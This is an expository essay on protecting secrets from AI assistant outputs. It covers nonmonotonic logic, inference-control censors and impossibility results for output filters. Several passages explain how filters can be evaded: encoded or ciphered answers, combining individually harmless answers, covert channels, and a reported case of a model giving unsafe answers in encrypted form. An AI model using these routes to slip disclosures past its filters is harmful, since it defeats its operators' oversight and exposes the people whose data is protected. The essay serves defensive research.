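In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and everyday reasoning lacks it. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, by Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, gives the example of someone who knows that most birds fly. This person infers that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, but gives up the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

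Kraus and colleagues asked which rules such reasoning should still obey. Write x ⇝ y for "if x, normally y", meaning that x is a good enough reason to believe y. A relation of this kind is cumulative if it obeys five rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | x ⇝ x | An employer who learns that Ana takes D accepts that she takes D. |
| Left logical equivalence | If x and y are logically equivalent and x ⇝ z, then y ⇝ z | Rewording a premise doesn't change what it supports. |
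| Right weakening | If x ⇝ y and y logically implies z, then x ⇝ z | An employer who accepts that Ana has H also accepts that she has H or K. |
| Cut | If x ⇝ y and (x and y) ⇝ z, then x ⇝ z | If D normally means H, and D together with H normally means sick leave, then D normally means sick leave. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If x ⇝ y and x ⇝ z, then (x and y) ⇝ z | If D normally means H and also normally means sick leave, then D together with H normally means sick leave. |

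Kraus and colleagues call these "rock-bottom properties" of a logical system, though they add that this may only reflect how little they know about weaker systems. A skeptic is most likely to question the Cut rule, which treats a plausible conclusion as being as secure as the assumptions behind it, so confidence does not fall over a long chain of reasoning.

### The two-question argument under these rules

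Suppose first that the employer takes the assistant's answers as facts. The employer's premise x then includes q and q→h. By reflexivity, x ⇝ x. Since x logically implies h, right weakening gives x ⇝ h. The proof uses only two of the five rules and works for any other deductive conclusion.

A cumulative reasoner therefore accepts everything that a classical reasoner would, plus some tentative conclusions. A censor has more to hide from a cumulative reasoner than from a classical one, so the word "cautious" is misleading here.

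An employer might instead treat the answers as evidence that is probably right. Let e be the evidence that the assistant answered yes to both questions. The employer finds each answer believable, so e ⇝ q and e ⇝ (q→h). It still follows that e ⇝ h:

1. By cautious monotonicity, (e and q) ⇝ (q→h).
2. By reflexivity and right weakening, (e and q and q→h) ⇝ (q and q→h), because the premise logically implies the conclusion.
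3. Cut combines steps 1 and 2 into (e and q) ⇝ (q and q→h).
4. Cut combines step 3 with e ⇝ q into e ⇝ (q and q→h).
5. Since q and q→h together imply h, right weakening gives e ⇝ h.

The first four steps are how Kraus and colleagues prove that accepted conclusions can be conjoined, a rule they call And.

The second form of the argument applies to the system's own conclusions. If a system accepts h, right weakening also commits it to "h or q" and "h or not q". A direct-statement censor removes h but keeps these two statements, and h follows from them again by the And rule and right weakening. The remaining statements therefore cannot be the full set of conclusions of any cumulative relation.

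### What a further answer can change

Tentative conclusions differ from deductions in that a recipient can lose them. Kraus and colleagues model this by ordering possible situations from more to less normal. The reasoner accepts whatever holds in all the most normal situations that fit the known facts. Ana's employer might order some of the possibilities like this:

| Order (1 = most normal) | Takes D | Has H | In a trial for another illness |
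|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no |

Before asking anything, the employer assumes that Ana neither takes D nor has H. After learning that she takes D, the employer moves to the second row and concludes that she has H. If the assistant adds that she is in a drug trial for another illness, the employer moves to the third row and concludes that she doesn't have H. This could not happen in classical logic, where a new premise can rule out situations but can't make a less normal situation the basis for a conclusion.

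A clinic could therefore protect a secret by releasing more information. Suppose Ana has H and is in the trial. If the clinic mentions the trial, the employer wrongly concludes that she doesn't have H, even though every answer was true. This works only if the trial is real and the clinic hasn't confirmed a→h, since a and a→h imply h whatever else is true. The employer also mustn't suspect that the clinic mentions trials to hide diagnoses. A later answer would restore the original conclusion if, for example, it revealed that the trial admits only people who also have H.

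The example also shows that a censor cannot assume that every part of a safe set of answers is safe, as it could in classical logic. "She takes D" and "she is in the trial" are safe together, but "she takes D" discloses h by itself. A refusing censor must therefore refuse the question about D if it comes first, but can answer both questions if the one about the trial comes first.

The largest safe sets from the classical proofs must also be rechecked. Each leaves open one chosen situation in which h is false. The set that contains a leaves open that Ana takes D without having H. The employer dismisses this possibility when no trial explains it, and so concludes h. The set that contains "a if and only if h" leaves open that she neither takes D nor has H. The employer finds this more normal than the truth, so that set is still safe. In general, a censor that keeps one of these sets protects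 the secret only if the recipient finds the chosen situation at least as normal as reality. Even then, the censor must test the answers one by one, because the recipient may see only some of them.

#### Expected answers

Kraus and colleagues show that cut and cautious monotonicity together amount to the principle that if x ⇝ y, then x has the same plausible consequences as "x and y". So receiving an answer they already expected does not change what the recipient believes.

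When an answer confirms something the recipient already expected, cautious monotonicity ensures that they lose no conclusions, and cut ensures that they gain none. Only cut matters for the immediate safety of the secret, because it ensures that such an answer can't make the employer accept h if they don't already. A censor with access to the employer's expectations could release the answer without running a new test.

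It would still have to record the answer, because confirming an expectation changes how someone responds to surprising news later. For example, an employer who knows that Ana takes D expects that she has H, so hearing the assistant confirm it changes none of the employer's beliefs. But if the employer later heard about the trial, they would still believe that Ana has H, whereas without the confirmation they would have dropped that belief. Confirming what people already suspect can therefore do harm even when it doesn't change their minds.

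#### Unexpected answers

Cautious monotonicity doesn't cover an answer that the recipient had no reason to expect, so the censor has to run a new test for it. A list of what the recipient currently accepts isn't enough for that test. In the table, an employer who knows nothing about Ana believes that she doesn't take D, and so accepts every statement of the form "if Ana takes D, then ...", including "if Ana takes D, she has K". The employer accepts that statement only because Ana seems not to take D, and will drop it on learning that she does.

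Kraus and colleagues make the same point with birds. "Normally, a bird either isn't a penguin or flies" is reasonable because most birds fly, but "If a bird is a penguin, it normally flies" is false. They prove that adding a general rule to the five that allows inferring the second kind of statement from the first restores full monotonicity, so the system can no longer handle exceptions.

The clinic's log must therefore contain the employer's general expectations as well as facts. Kraus and colleagues separate three kinds of information: fixed constraints, such as "penguins are birds"; general rules of the form "if x, normally y"; and facts about the case at hand. The clinic can only guess how surprised the employer would be if a healthy person took D.

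### Accepting whatever is probable enough

The five rules do not fit every sensible notion of acceptance. Suppose the employer accepts a statement when its probability is at least 0.9. Imagine 100 equally likely cases that fit the employer's evidence:

| | h true | h false |
|---|---|---|
| q true | 80 | 10 |
| q false | 0 | 10 |

The statements q and q→h are each true in 90 cases, since q→h fails only in the 10 cases where q is true and h is false. The employer accepts both. But h is true in only 80 cases, so the employer doesn't accept it, and the two-question argument fails.

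The figure of 0.8 is the worst case for two such premises. Each is false with probability at most 0.1, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.2. With ten premises at 0.9, the same calculation gives a worst case of 0.

The table also breaks cautious monotonicity. If the employer learns that q is true, as expected, 90 cases remain. q→h holds in 80 of them, so its probability falls to about 0.89 and the employer stops accepting it. Kraus and colleagues note that a probability threshold below 1 invalidates both cut and cautious monotonicity. A different probabilistic interpretation, by Ernest Adams, does satisfy cut. It requires only that making the premises certain enough can bring the conclusion as close to certainty as you like. For example, two premises that each have probability 0.999 guarantee a conclusion with probability at least 0.998.

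This is the strongest argument that tentative reasoning helps a censor that blocks only direct statements, but the help is small.

Even a probability of 0.8 would be a serious disclosure if only one person in a hundred has H. The argument also fails only when the employer doubts the answers. If the employer trusts them completely, q and q→h each have probability 1, so h must have probability 1 too. The clinic would therefore be relying on its assistant's reputation for mistakes to protect h. Experiments would have to establish how consistent model answers are.

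### When the order of answers matters

Raymond Reiter's default logic expresses tentative reasoning through rules called defaults. A simple default has the form "if x holds and nothing so far contradicts y, conclude y". When two defaults conflict, applying one can block the other, so the same facts can support several sets of conclusions. Each set is an admissible reading, and a skeptical reasoner accepts only the conclusions that all the sets share.

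Kraus and colleagues credit David Makinson with showing that default logic satisfies cut but can violate cautious monotonicity, even with simple defaults like these. Suppose the employer reasons with two of them:

- If Ana attends the specialist clinic, conclude that she has H.
- If she has H or K, conclude that she doesn't have H, because K is much more common.

The employer learns that Ana attends the specialist clinic. The first default applies, so the employer concludes that she has H, and therefore that she has H or K. The second default can't apply, because its conclusion would contradict h. The only reading therefore contains h.

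Now the assistant confirms that Ana has H or K. This time the second default can apply first, because "H or K" no longer depends on h. That creates a second reading in which Ana has K and not H. A skeptical employer therefore stops accepting h, even though the assistant only confirmed something the employer already believed.

The result therefore depends on when the employer draws conclusions. An employer who noted "Ana has H" as a fact after the first answer will still believe it after the second, but one who hears both answers before drawing conclusions will not. Under a cumulative relation the two employers would always agree, because adding an accepted conclusion to the premises does not change what follows from them. For recipients who reason by default logic, a censor would have to model the content and order of the answers and when recipients accept conclusions as facts.

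### Credulous and skeptical readers

Inoue, Sakama and Wiese (2011), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction*, studied how to publish a whole database safely when its readers are credulous. In their example, a patient with a record of one medicine (Medi1) and no record of another (Medi2) has AIDS or flu. The database records only Medi1 for Pete, so it has two admissible readings, one in which he has AIDS and one in which he has flu. A skeptical reader learns only that he has one or the other, while a credulous reader accepts that he has AIDS because this holds in one reading.

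Inoue and colleagues count a published version as safe if no reading of it contains a protected statement, even after readers add what they already know. If the policy protects AIDS diagnoses, the publisher has to delete Mary's. For Pete, there are three options:

- delete the record that he takes Medi1;
- delete the general rule;
- add a false record that he takes Medi2.

They prove that their method, which searches with a standard logic-programming solver, finds exactly the safe versions that involve no unnecessary changes. They accept that the third option can mislead readers, which is dangerous in a medical database. Biskup and Weibert preferred refusals to lies for the same reason.

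Protecting against credulous readers is stricter than protecting against skeptical ones, because anything that holds in every reading also holds in at least one. It also guards against some later disclosures. If the database later recorded that Pete doesn't have flu, only one reading would remain, and a skeptical reader would conclude that he has AIDS.

The stricter standard rules out answers that earlier censors allowed. For example, the censor that combines lying with refusal confirms that Ana has H or K. A credulous reader would find one reading in which she has H and another in which she has K, and would accept each conclusion. Inoue and colleagues therefore treat protecting an "or" statement as protecting each of its parts.

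The rule about medicines also shows how deleting a fact can disclose a secret. If Pete's record had listed both medicines, the rule would not have applied, and readers would have inferred nothing about AIDS. A publisher who then deleted Medi2 to protect his privacy would have created the inference. In classical logic, by contrast, deleting a statement never allows new conclusions. A filter that removes sensitive details from text risks disclosing secrets whenever readers draw conclusions from what is missing.

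Inoue and colleagues left skeptical readers to later work.

### An attacker who infers what a system believes

*Preserving confidentiality while reacting on iterated queries and belief revisions* (Biskup and Tadros, 2013) considers a skeptical attacker and a system that itself reasons tentatively. The secrets are the system's beliefs, which the attacker infers from the system's reactions. *Belief Change Operations under Confidentiality Requirements in Multiagent Systems* (Tadros, 2013) works through an example where a manufacturer's software agent deals with a supplier's.

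The manufacturer's agent starts with a set of assertions and derives beliefs from them using a fixed consequence relation. It hides the relation and some of the assertions. The supplier's agent can ask questions and offer new information, which the manufacturer's agent accepts unless it finds the information contradictory given what it already holds.

The supplier doesn't know the manufacturer's consequence relation, but it knows some rules the relation obeys. After each reaction, it discards every relation that would have led to a different reaction. It then attributes a belief to the manufacturer only if that belief follows under every remaining relation. This is skeptical inference applied to consequence relations instead of readings.

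In one scenario, the supplier wants to know whether the manufacturer believes that a product's feasibility study succeeded (r). Let q be "supplier 1 can deliver part 2". The supplier takes three steps:

1. It asks about q. The answer is "undefined", so the manufacturer believes neither q nor its negation.
2. It asks about q→r and receives "yes".
3. It offers q as information, and the manufacturer accepts it.

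The manufacturer now believes q. To conclude that the manufacturer also believes r, the supplier has to know that the manufacturer still believes q→r. Cautious monotonicity doesn't settle this, because the manufacturer didn't expect q. The supplier instead relies on a stronger rule, rational monotony, under which learning something you hadn't ruled out removes no earlier conclusion. The manufacturer therefore still believes q→r, and the And rule and right weakening yield r.

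This is the two-question argument, except that the attacker supplies one of the premises. The manufacturer didn't believe r until the supplier told it q. An outsider can work out more about a system's beliefs the more rules its reasoning obeys.

Rejecting a claim can reveal just as much. In a second scenario, the supplier says that it can't deliver both part 1 and part 2, and the manufacturer accepts this. The supplier then asks whether being unable to deliver part 1 would mean that the manufacturer has a deal with a rival for that part, and the manufacturer answers "yes". When the supplier then claims that it can't deliver part 2, the manufacturer rejects the claim, so it must believe that the supplier can deliver part 2. It must therefore also believe that the supplier can't deliver part 1 and that the deal with the rival exists.

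Tadros's defence works like the refusing censor for databases. It refuses a question, whatever the true answer, if any answer the supplier can't already rule out would let the supplier infer a protected belief. When the supplier offers information, the defence sometimes has to hide the fact that the manufacturer accepted it. Biskup and Tadros prove that these procedures protect the secrets even from an attacker who takes the procedures into account.

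The supplier also has to allow for assertions it can't see, and there are infinitely many sets of these to consider. Tadros proves that if the reasoning rules have a certain syntactic form, the supplier's skeptical conclusions are the same as if the manufacturer had hidden nothing. Many well-known rules have this form, including rational monotony. The censor can then run its test with an automated theorem prover.

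These guarantees hold only against a skeptical attacker. A supplier who acts on a belief that follows under most, but not all, of the remaining relations could still guess the secret correctly. Tadros also assumes that the supplier starts with no observations of how the manufacturer reasons, but people who question a public chatbot have often seen thousands of its answers.

### Prompts as a ranked consequence relation

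*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) applies this kind of logic to language models. It represents a prompt as a set of requirements together with a ranking of possible situations. A prompt entails a statement if the statement holds in all the best-ranked situations that meet the requirements. This works like the table of situations for Ana's employer, except that the prompt supplies the ranking.

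The proofs show that if the ranking stays fixed, entailed statements can be weakened and conjoined. A prompt that entails q and q→h therefore entails h, even if a filter removes h from the text.

They also prove a form of cautious monotonicity, assuming that adding an entailed statement to the requirements leaves the best-ranked situations unchanged. This assumption is unnecessary when the ranking is fixed. If a statement already holds in all the best-ranked situations, requiring it removes none of them and can't make any others best-ranked. So prompts with a fixed ranking give a cumulative relation without further conditions.

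New instructions can change the ranking, and earlier conclusions may then no longer follow. Alpay and Alakkad let later instructions take priority over earlier ones, as when a request for a new role overrides a default style. They show that every old conclusion survives a new instruction exactly when everything true in all the previously selected situations is also true in all the newly selected ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it gives no way to check the condition for a real model. It still matters for filters, because the recipient usually writes the prompts and can change the ranking in the middle of a conversation, so a system that passed a test under one prompt may fail it under the next.

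The theory describes a model's behaviour from outside, and Alpay and Alakkad do not claim that a network contains anything like these situations. They also separate what a context commits a model to from what the model writes. A model can rarely produce the one answer its context determines, or reliably produce an answer its context doesn't determine. When they add probabilities, they count a statement as a commitment only if its probability is exactly 1. This ensures that anything that follows from the commitments is also a commitment, which a threshold of 0.9 would not do, but few statements about a real patient would qualify.

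## Proofs about whether a filter can recognise forbidden content

The censors in the earlier proofs receive questions and answers in a formal language, which specifies exactly what each answer means. An output filter on a chatbot receives free text and has to interpret it before it can test anything. Several proofs show that this first step has limits, even when the filter has only one text to check.

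### Text that describes a program

Suppose the clinic's assistant also writes small programs for the staff, and the clinic forbids any program that would delete patient records. A filter that blocks every program containing a delete command would also block harmless programs in which the command never runs. To be right every time, the filter has to predict what each program will do.

A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and delete the records if it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. A filter that judged every program correctly could settle any question of this form automatically. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, which rules out such a filter. Mathematicians call a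 yes-or-no problem undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied this to output filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and developed the argument further in *Position* (2024). They call judging text by its meaning instead of its wording "semantic censorship". Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that judges programs by their behaviour must therefore get some of them wrong. Since chatbots can write programs, a filter that judges everything a chatbot writes must also make some mistakes.

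Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce texts of limited length. They also accept that undecidability guarantees only that some hard cases exist, which attackers may not be able to find or use. For practical evidence, they cite malware detection, where a program's behaviour has proved difficult to predict when its author is trying to evade it.

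### When an exact filter exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out precisely which policies a filter can enforce without error. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, whereas the database researchers define it as a list of protected statements. A filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden text, so even a useless filter that blocks everything is sound. A sound filter is *exact* if it also passes every permitted text.

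The main theorem assumes that the model could produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a filter that blocks all the forbidden texts and no others exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and any filter that passes every permitted text also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

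The first part follows almost immediately, since an exact filter is itself an algorithm that decides the policy. The second part holds because a finite number of mistakes can be corrected with a finite list of exceptions. If a sound filter wrongly blocked only 500 texts, adding those texts as exceptions would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The argument requires only that such a list exists, not that anyone knows which texts are on it.

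A filter that is itself a language model has the same limit, because it is also an algorithm. Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit. Amer and colleagues prove that for any filter that decides partly at random, there is some text on which it is wrong at least half the time.

Whether an exact filter exists can depend on small differences in the policy:

| What the policy forbids | Exact filter? |
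|---|---|
| texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | yes |
| all false sentences of ordinary arithmetic, and no true ones | no |
| all false sentences of arithmetic with addition alone, and no true ones | yes |
| programs that would ever perform a harmful action | no |
| programs that would perform one within a set number of steps | yes |
| texts that would lead an idealised recipient to a harmful action | no |

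The idealised recipient in the last row follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. No person is like this, and Amer and colleagues stress that they haven't proved a theorem about persuasion.

For programs, a monitor can get around this problem and enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided it sees every action beforehand and can stop it. The clinic's database could reject delete commands, so nobody would have to predict which programs will issue them. This doesn't help with secrets, because the harmful action is delivering the text. The monitor would have to judge the text before releasing it, which is the filter's original task.

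#### Limited length and ordinary use

Deployed models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. An exact filter therefore exists for any length limit, however complicated the policy, because a complete list of the forbidden texts would serve as one.

That doesn't mean anyone can build it. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, far too many to check one by one. Amer and colleagues also prove that if the unlimited policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit. But they note this doesn't show that the filter for any particular limit is unavailable or computationally demanding. The theorem leaves open how hard it is to build a filter for a particular chatbot.

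A more serious objection is that counting errors doesn't measure how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that even an undecidable policy has sound filters that make very few mistakes in ordinary use. Some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set never releases a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Someone would still have to find out which texts in the set are permitted, but undecidability alone doesn't imply that a filter performs badly on typical outputs. Amer and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but virus scanners are still useful.

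Attackers don't produce typical outputs, though. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks get a forbidden text past the filter, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however accurate the filter is on ordinary text. This calculation applies to decidable policies too. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and a kind of attacker, because inspecting text can't exactly enforce a rule that a system must *never* output something.

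Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured how often harmful outputs got past filters under adversarial prompts. The rate fell as the filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero for every model they tested. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining cases may be mislabelled. The levelling-off also doesn't show whether a better filter using the same amount of computation would have caught the rest.

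### Answers in code

A second result from Glukhov and colleagues applies to texts of limited length. It starts from the reasonable requirement that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version the recipient can decode should be forbidden too. For example, a filter that blocks "Ana has H" in English should also block it in French if the employer reads French.

The filter usually lacks information about what the recipient can decode. Suppose the recipient might know any reversible code, and the model can apply any code it is given. One such code swaps the forbidden text "Ana has H" with the harmless text "The clinic opens at nine" and leaves every other text unchanged. A recipient who knew this code could decode the harmless text as Ana's diagnosis, so the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to every other text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter that meets the requirement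 must either permit everything or permit nothing.

Amer and colleagues explain why this is compatible with the result that an exact filter exists for every length limit. Their own policy is a fixed set of texts, while the policy in the decoding proof depends on the recipient's knowledge. A filter with a complete list of forbidden texts can block all of them, but it can't guarantee that the remaining texts don't carry the same message.

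The proof uses a strict definition of forbidden content. "The clinic opens at nine" discloses Ana's diagnosis only if the model was using the code. If the model was just answering a question about opening times, a recipient who knows the code learns nothing about Ana. The filter can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone, so it has to block the sentence in both.

A filter that also reads the user's messages has an advantage, since the user normally has to explain the code to the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, but they argue that judging instructions for a code is also undecidable because the instructions are a kind of program. The same objections apply to this argument. A filter can refuse requests for coded answers without understanding every possible code, although it would then also refuse some people who want text encoded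 for innocent reasons.

The database censors avoid this problem by interpreting each answer together with its question. If a question makes "nine" mean that Ana has H, a log-and-test censor treats "nine" as *h* and blocks it. A filter that receives only the word "nine" can't interpret it this way.

The other assumption is that the model can apply any code it is given. Glukhov and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models might not satisfy this assumption, but that models with tools for running programs could. They also reported that GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, gave unsafe answers in encrypted form and that other models didn't recognise the answers as harmful. An attacker therefore doesn't need the theorem's unlimited choice of codes if a filter misses a simple one.

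### Harm that takes too much computation to detect

A filter might also fail because recognising harm would take too long. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume a measure that gives every text a harm score. The model and the filter can't consult this measure while running, though they may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless texts. The filter sees both the prompt and the answer.

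They prove that for every model M whose outputs are varied enough, there is another model M′ and an altered harm measure with these properties:

- the altered measure scores the outputs of M′ as harmful;
- on the outputs of M, it almost always agrees with the original measure;
- no efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M.

M′ takes about as long to run as M. If M is harmless, a filter that passes M's outputs will therefore pass the harmful outputs of M′ almost as often.

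An "efficient" filter here means any filter whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, even if it runs for longer than the model. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates but have not proved them secure.

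The output result applies even to filters with at least as much computing power as the model. The requirement that the filter have less belongs to a separate theorem about prompt filters, which check requests before the model sees them. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reported this theorem and concluded that it should hold for "any filter-based alignment system". That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem shows only that some models can't be protected in this way.

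Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their prompt-filter proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

#### The hidden measure of harm

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to the role of the harm measure in the output theorem. If the measure were computable, it could serve as the filter, so Ball and colleagues have to use one that the filter can't compute. Ball and colleagues then alter the measure and the model together. Villa and colleagues describe the altered model, M′, as sending the altered measure a message through a covert channel that the filter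 can't detect. They add that such a model violates their own basic requirement that a system should behave acceptably when nobody is attacking it.

This objection is strong for many kinds of harm. For example, whether instructions for a weapon are dangerous depends mainly on what people can do with them, not on a secret signal that only the measure can detect.

The argument is weaker for protected information. A recipient who shares a code with the model is rather like the altered measure, because the text discloses *h* only to that recipient. But the model would have to cooperate with the recipient, and the measure in the main proof does far more computation than any real recipient could. Ball and colleagues note that a measure requiring less computation would also work, but the guarantee would then cover only correspondingly weaker filters.

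Ball and colleagues prove that no filter outside the model can be guaranteed to work for every possible model and every possible kind of harm. Their conclusion, that safety can't be achieved by filters outside the model, is broader than this proof supports. Villa and colleagues prove that a system made of an answering model and a separate filter meets their requirements if each part meets its own. External filtering therefore remains a possible design, but they assume a good filter instead of showing how to build one. They also accept that the filter may have to be about as complex as the model.

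### Texts that are each correctly judged harmless

Even a filter that blocked exactly the texts that disclose *h* on their own would correctly pass both *a* and *a→h*, although the two answers together disclose *h*.

Better recognition of forbidden content therefore can't stop permitted answers from implying protected information. Amer and colleagues expressly exclude attacks that combine several permitted outputs from their analysis, and Glukhov and colleagues treat them separately from their proofs about single texts. Determining how much a series of answers can leak requires other proofs.

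Implied disclosure does not depend on undecidability either. A computer could check the four situations in Ana's case instantly, but a censor that looks only for direct statements never runs that check.

If a policy forbids "Ana has H" but permits "Ana doesn't have H", an exact filter's refusal can reveal that Ana has H. Censors that refuse only when the true answer is harmful leak information in the same way.

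The theorem of Amer and colleagues is relevant to implied disclosure if the filter treats a whole conversation as one text. The forbidden conversations are those whose answers, together with background knowledge, imply a protected statement. If all the statements are built from a fixed list of single facts, as in Ana's case, the filter can check every combination of those facts being true or false, and so block exactly the forbidden conversations. In full first-order logic, however, implication is undecidable, so if the system could produce any conversation in that language, a filter that blocked every forbidden conversation would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones.

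A chatbot's operator can't restrict the language as the database researchers did, and a mistake in recognising one text can make the tests on later texts wrong. Suppose the assistant says that Ana "is on the usual tablets from Dr Lee", and the employer knows that those tablets are D. If the filter doesn't recognise this statement as *a*, it won't add *a* to the log. When someone later asks what D is for, the censor tests *a→h* against the incomplete log, finds no disclosure and releases the answer.

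## Bounds on how much a series of answers can leak

Answers pass the logical tests for disclosure if they leave open at least one situation in which Ana is healthy. Answers that raise an employer's estimate of the probability that she has H from 1% to 95% therefore pass, but most people would say that they had disclosed her condition. To limit this kind of disclosure, a censor has to measure how far each answer shifts a recipient's beliefs and how the shifts add up.

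### How uncertain answers add up

Suppose the employer thinks Ana is as likely to have H as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The assistant answers questions that bear on h, and each answer points the right way with probability 0.75, perhaps because the clinic adds errors on purpose. An answer that points to H has probability 0.75 if Ana has H and 0.25 if she doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the employer multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. If an answer points the other way, the employer multiplies the odds by 1/3.

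If the errors are independent, the factors multiply. Three answers that all point to H give odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. Two that point to H and one that points away give 3 to 1, the same as a single answer. However many answers the employer collects, none proves h, so a purely logical test would release them all.

The outcome also depends on how likely the employer thinks H is before seeing any answers. If only one person in a hundred has H, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Three agreeing answers then raise the probability to 21%, and five raise it to 71%.

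### Measuring the leak

Glukhov and colleagues proposed a way to measure such shifts for language models. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce forbidden text, and each attempt either works or doesn't. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident of the answer to a forbidden question, so even a slightly helpful reply counts as a gain.

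For a single protected answer, they define the leak as

p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

where p is the probability that the recipient gave the protected answer beforehand and p′ is the probability afterwards. In words, the leak is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer now seems, multiplied by how likely it now seems. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

The logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Only the first leaves the recipient confident, so the measure multiplies the logarithm by p′. The first rise then counts as 2.85 bits and the second as 0.03.

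An operator has to choose a censor before knowing what it will say, so Glukhov and colleagues average over the possible replies. They call the result expected impermissible information leakage, written L here:

L = Σ_R P(R) × Σ_{s in F} p(s | R) × log₂[ p(s | R) / p(s) ]

R is a possible series of replies, and F is the set of protected answers to the forbidden question. For each series, the calculation adds up the leaks for all the protected answers. It then averages these totals, weighting each series by its probability.

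Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, has the same formula except that the inner sum covers every possible answer, including the permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues leave those out because an operator who forbids "Ana has H" does not mind if a recipient becomes sure she is healthy. In the example with even odds, one answer carries 0.19 bits of mutual information about Ana's condition, but L is 0.09 because half of that information concerns her being healthy. A clinic that wants to hide *whether* she has H can put both h and ¬h in F, which makes the two measures equal.

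L can understate the exposure of rare secrets because the proofs average over everything the recipient considers possible, including the cases in which Ana is healthy. If one person in a hundred has H and the assistant tells the truth about everyone, L is 0.01 × log₂(100), or about 0.07 bits. That is less than the leak from one unreliable answer at even odds, yet the assistant has fully exposed every patient who has H.

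### A limit over several answers

Glukhov and colleagues call a censor an information censorship mechanism with bound ε over k interactions if

L ≤ ε for every starting belief in Φ and every list of k questions.

Φ is a set of beliefs that recipients might start with. Including a wide range of beliefs reduces the problem with rare secrets. For instance, if Φ includes even odds, telling the truth about H leaks 0.5 bits, which exceeds any lower limit. But the clinic still has to decide what belongs in Φ, just as it had to guess what to enter in a recipient's log.

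Checking every list of k questions soon becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues asked what a limit on each single answer implies for the whole series. They assume that the censor is non-adaptive, meaning that it can't take earlier answers into account. This is realistic because a recipient can ask each question in a separate conversation. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, then

L(k answers) ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

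where D_j measures how strongly answer j depends on the answers before it, given the secret. In words, the total leak is at most k times the limit for one answer, plus a correction for the connections between answers.

The corrections are zero when the answers are independent given the secret, as they are in the example with even odds. There the limit for one answer is 0.094 bits, and complete disclosure would be 0.5:

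| Number of answers | Chance that the majority is right | Actual leak (bits) | kε (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The actual leak grows more slowly than kε because later answers partly repeat what the employer has already learned. By the ninth answer, kε exceeds the total amount that could leak, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

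When the answers are connected, the corrections can account for the whole leak. Suppose the employer gives even odds to both q (the clinic has a car park) and h, and asks whether q is true and whether "q if and only if h" is true. Neither answer alone shifts the employer's belief about Ana, so ε could be zero. Together they settle whether she has H. The theorem still holds, because D₂ is 0.5 bits, but a censor that limits only the leak from each answer would release both. The two-question argument therefore also works against a censor that measures probabilities.

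The theorem also takes its worst case only over lists of questions fixed in advance, but a real recipient usually reads each answer before choosing the next question.

### Answering at random

To show that a censor can meet the limit for single answers, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. Their censor passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty reply. They set

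t = min(ε / L_max, 1)

where L_max is the largest leak that one uncensored answer could cause. In words, divide the leak the operator will tolerate by the worst leak possible, and answer that fraction of the time. If even the worst leak is tolerable, always answer.

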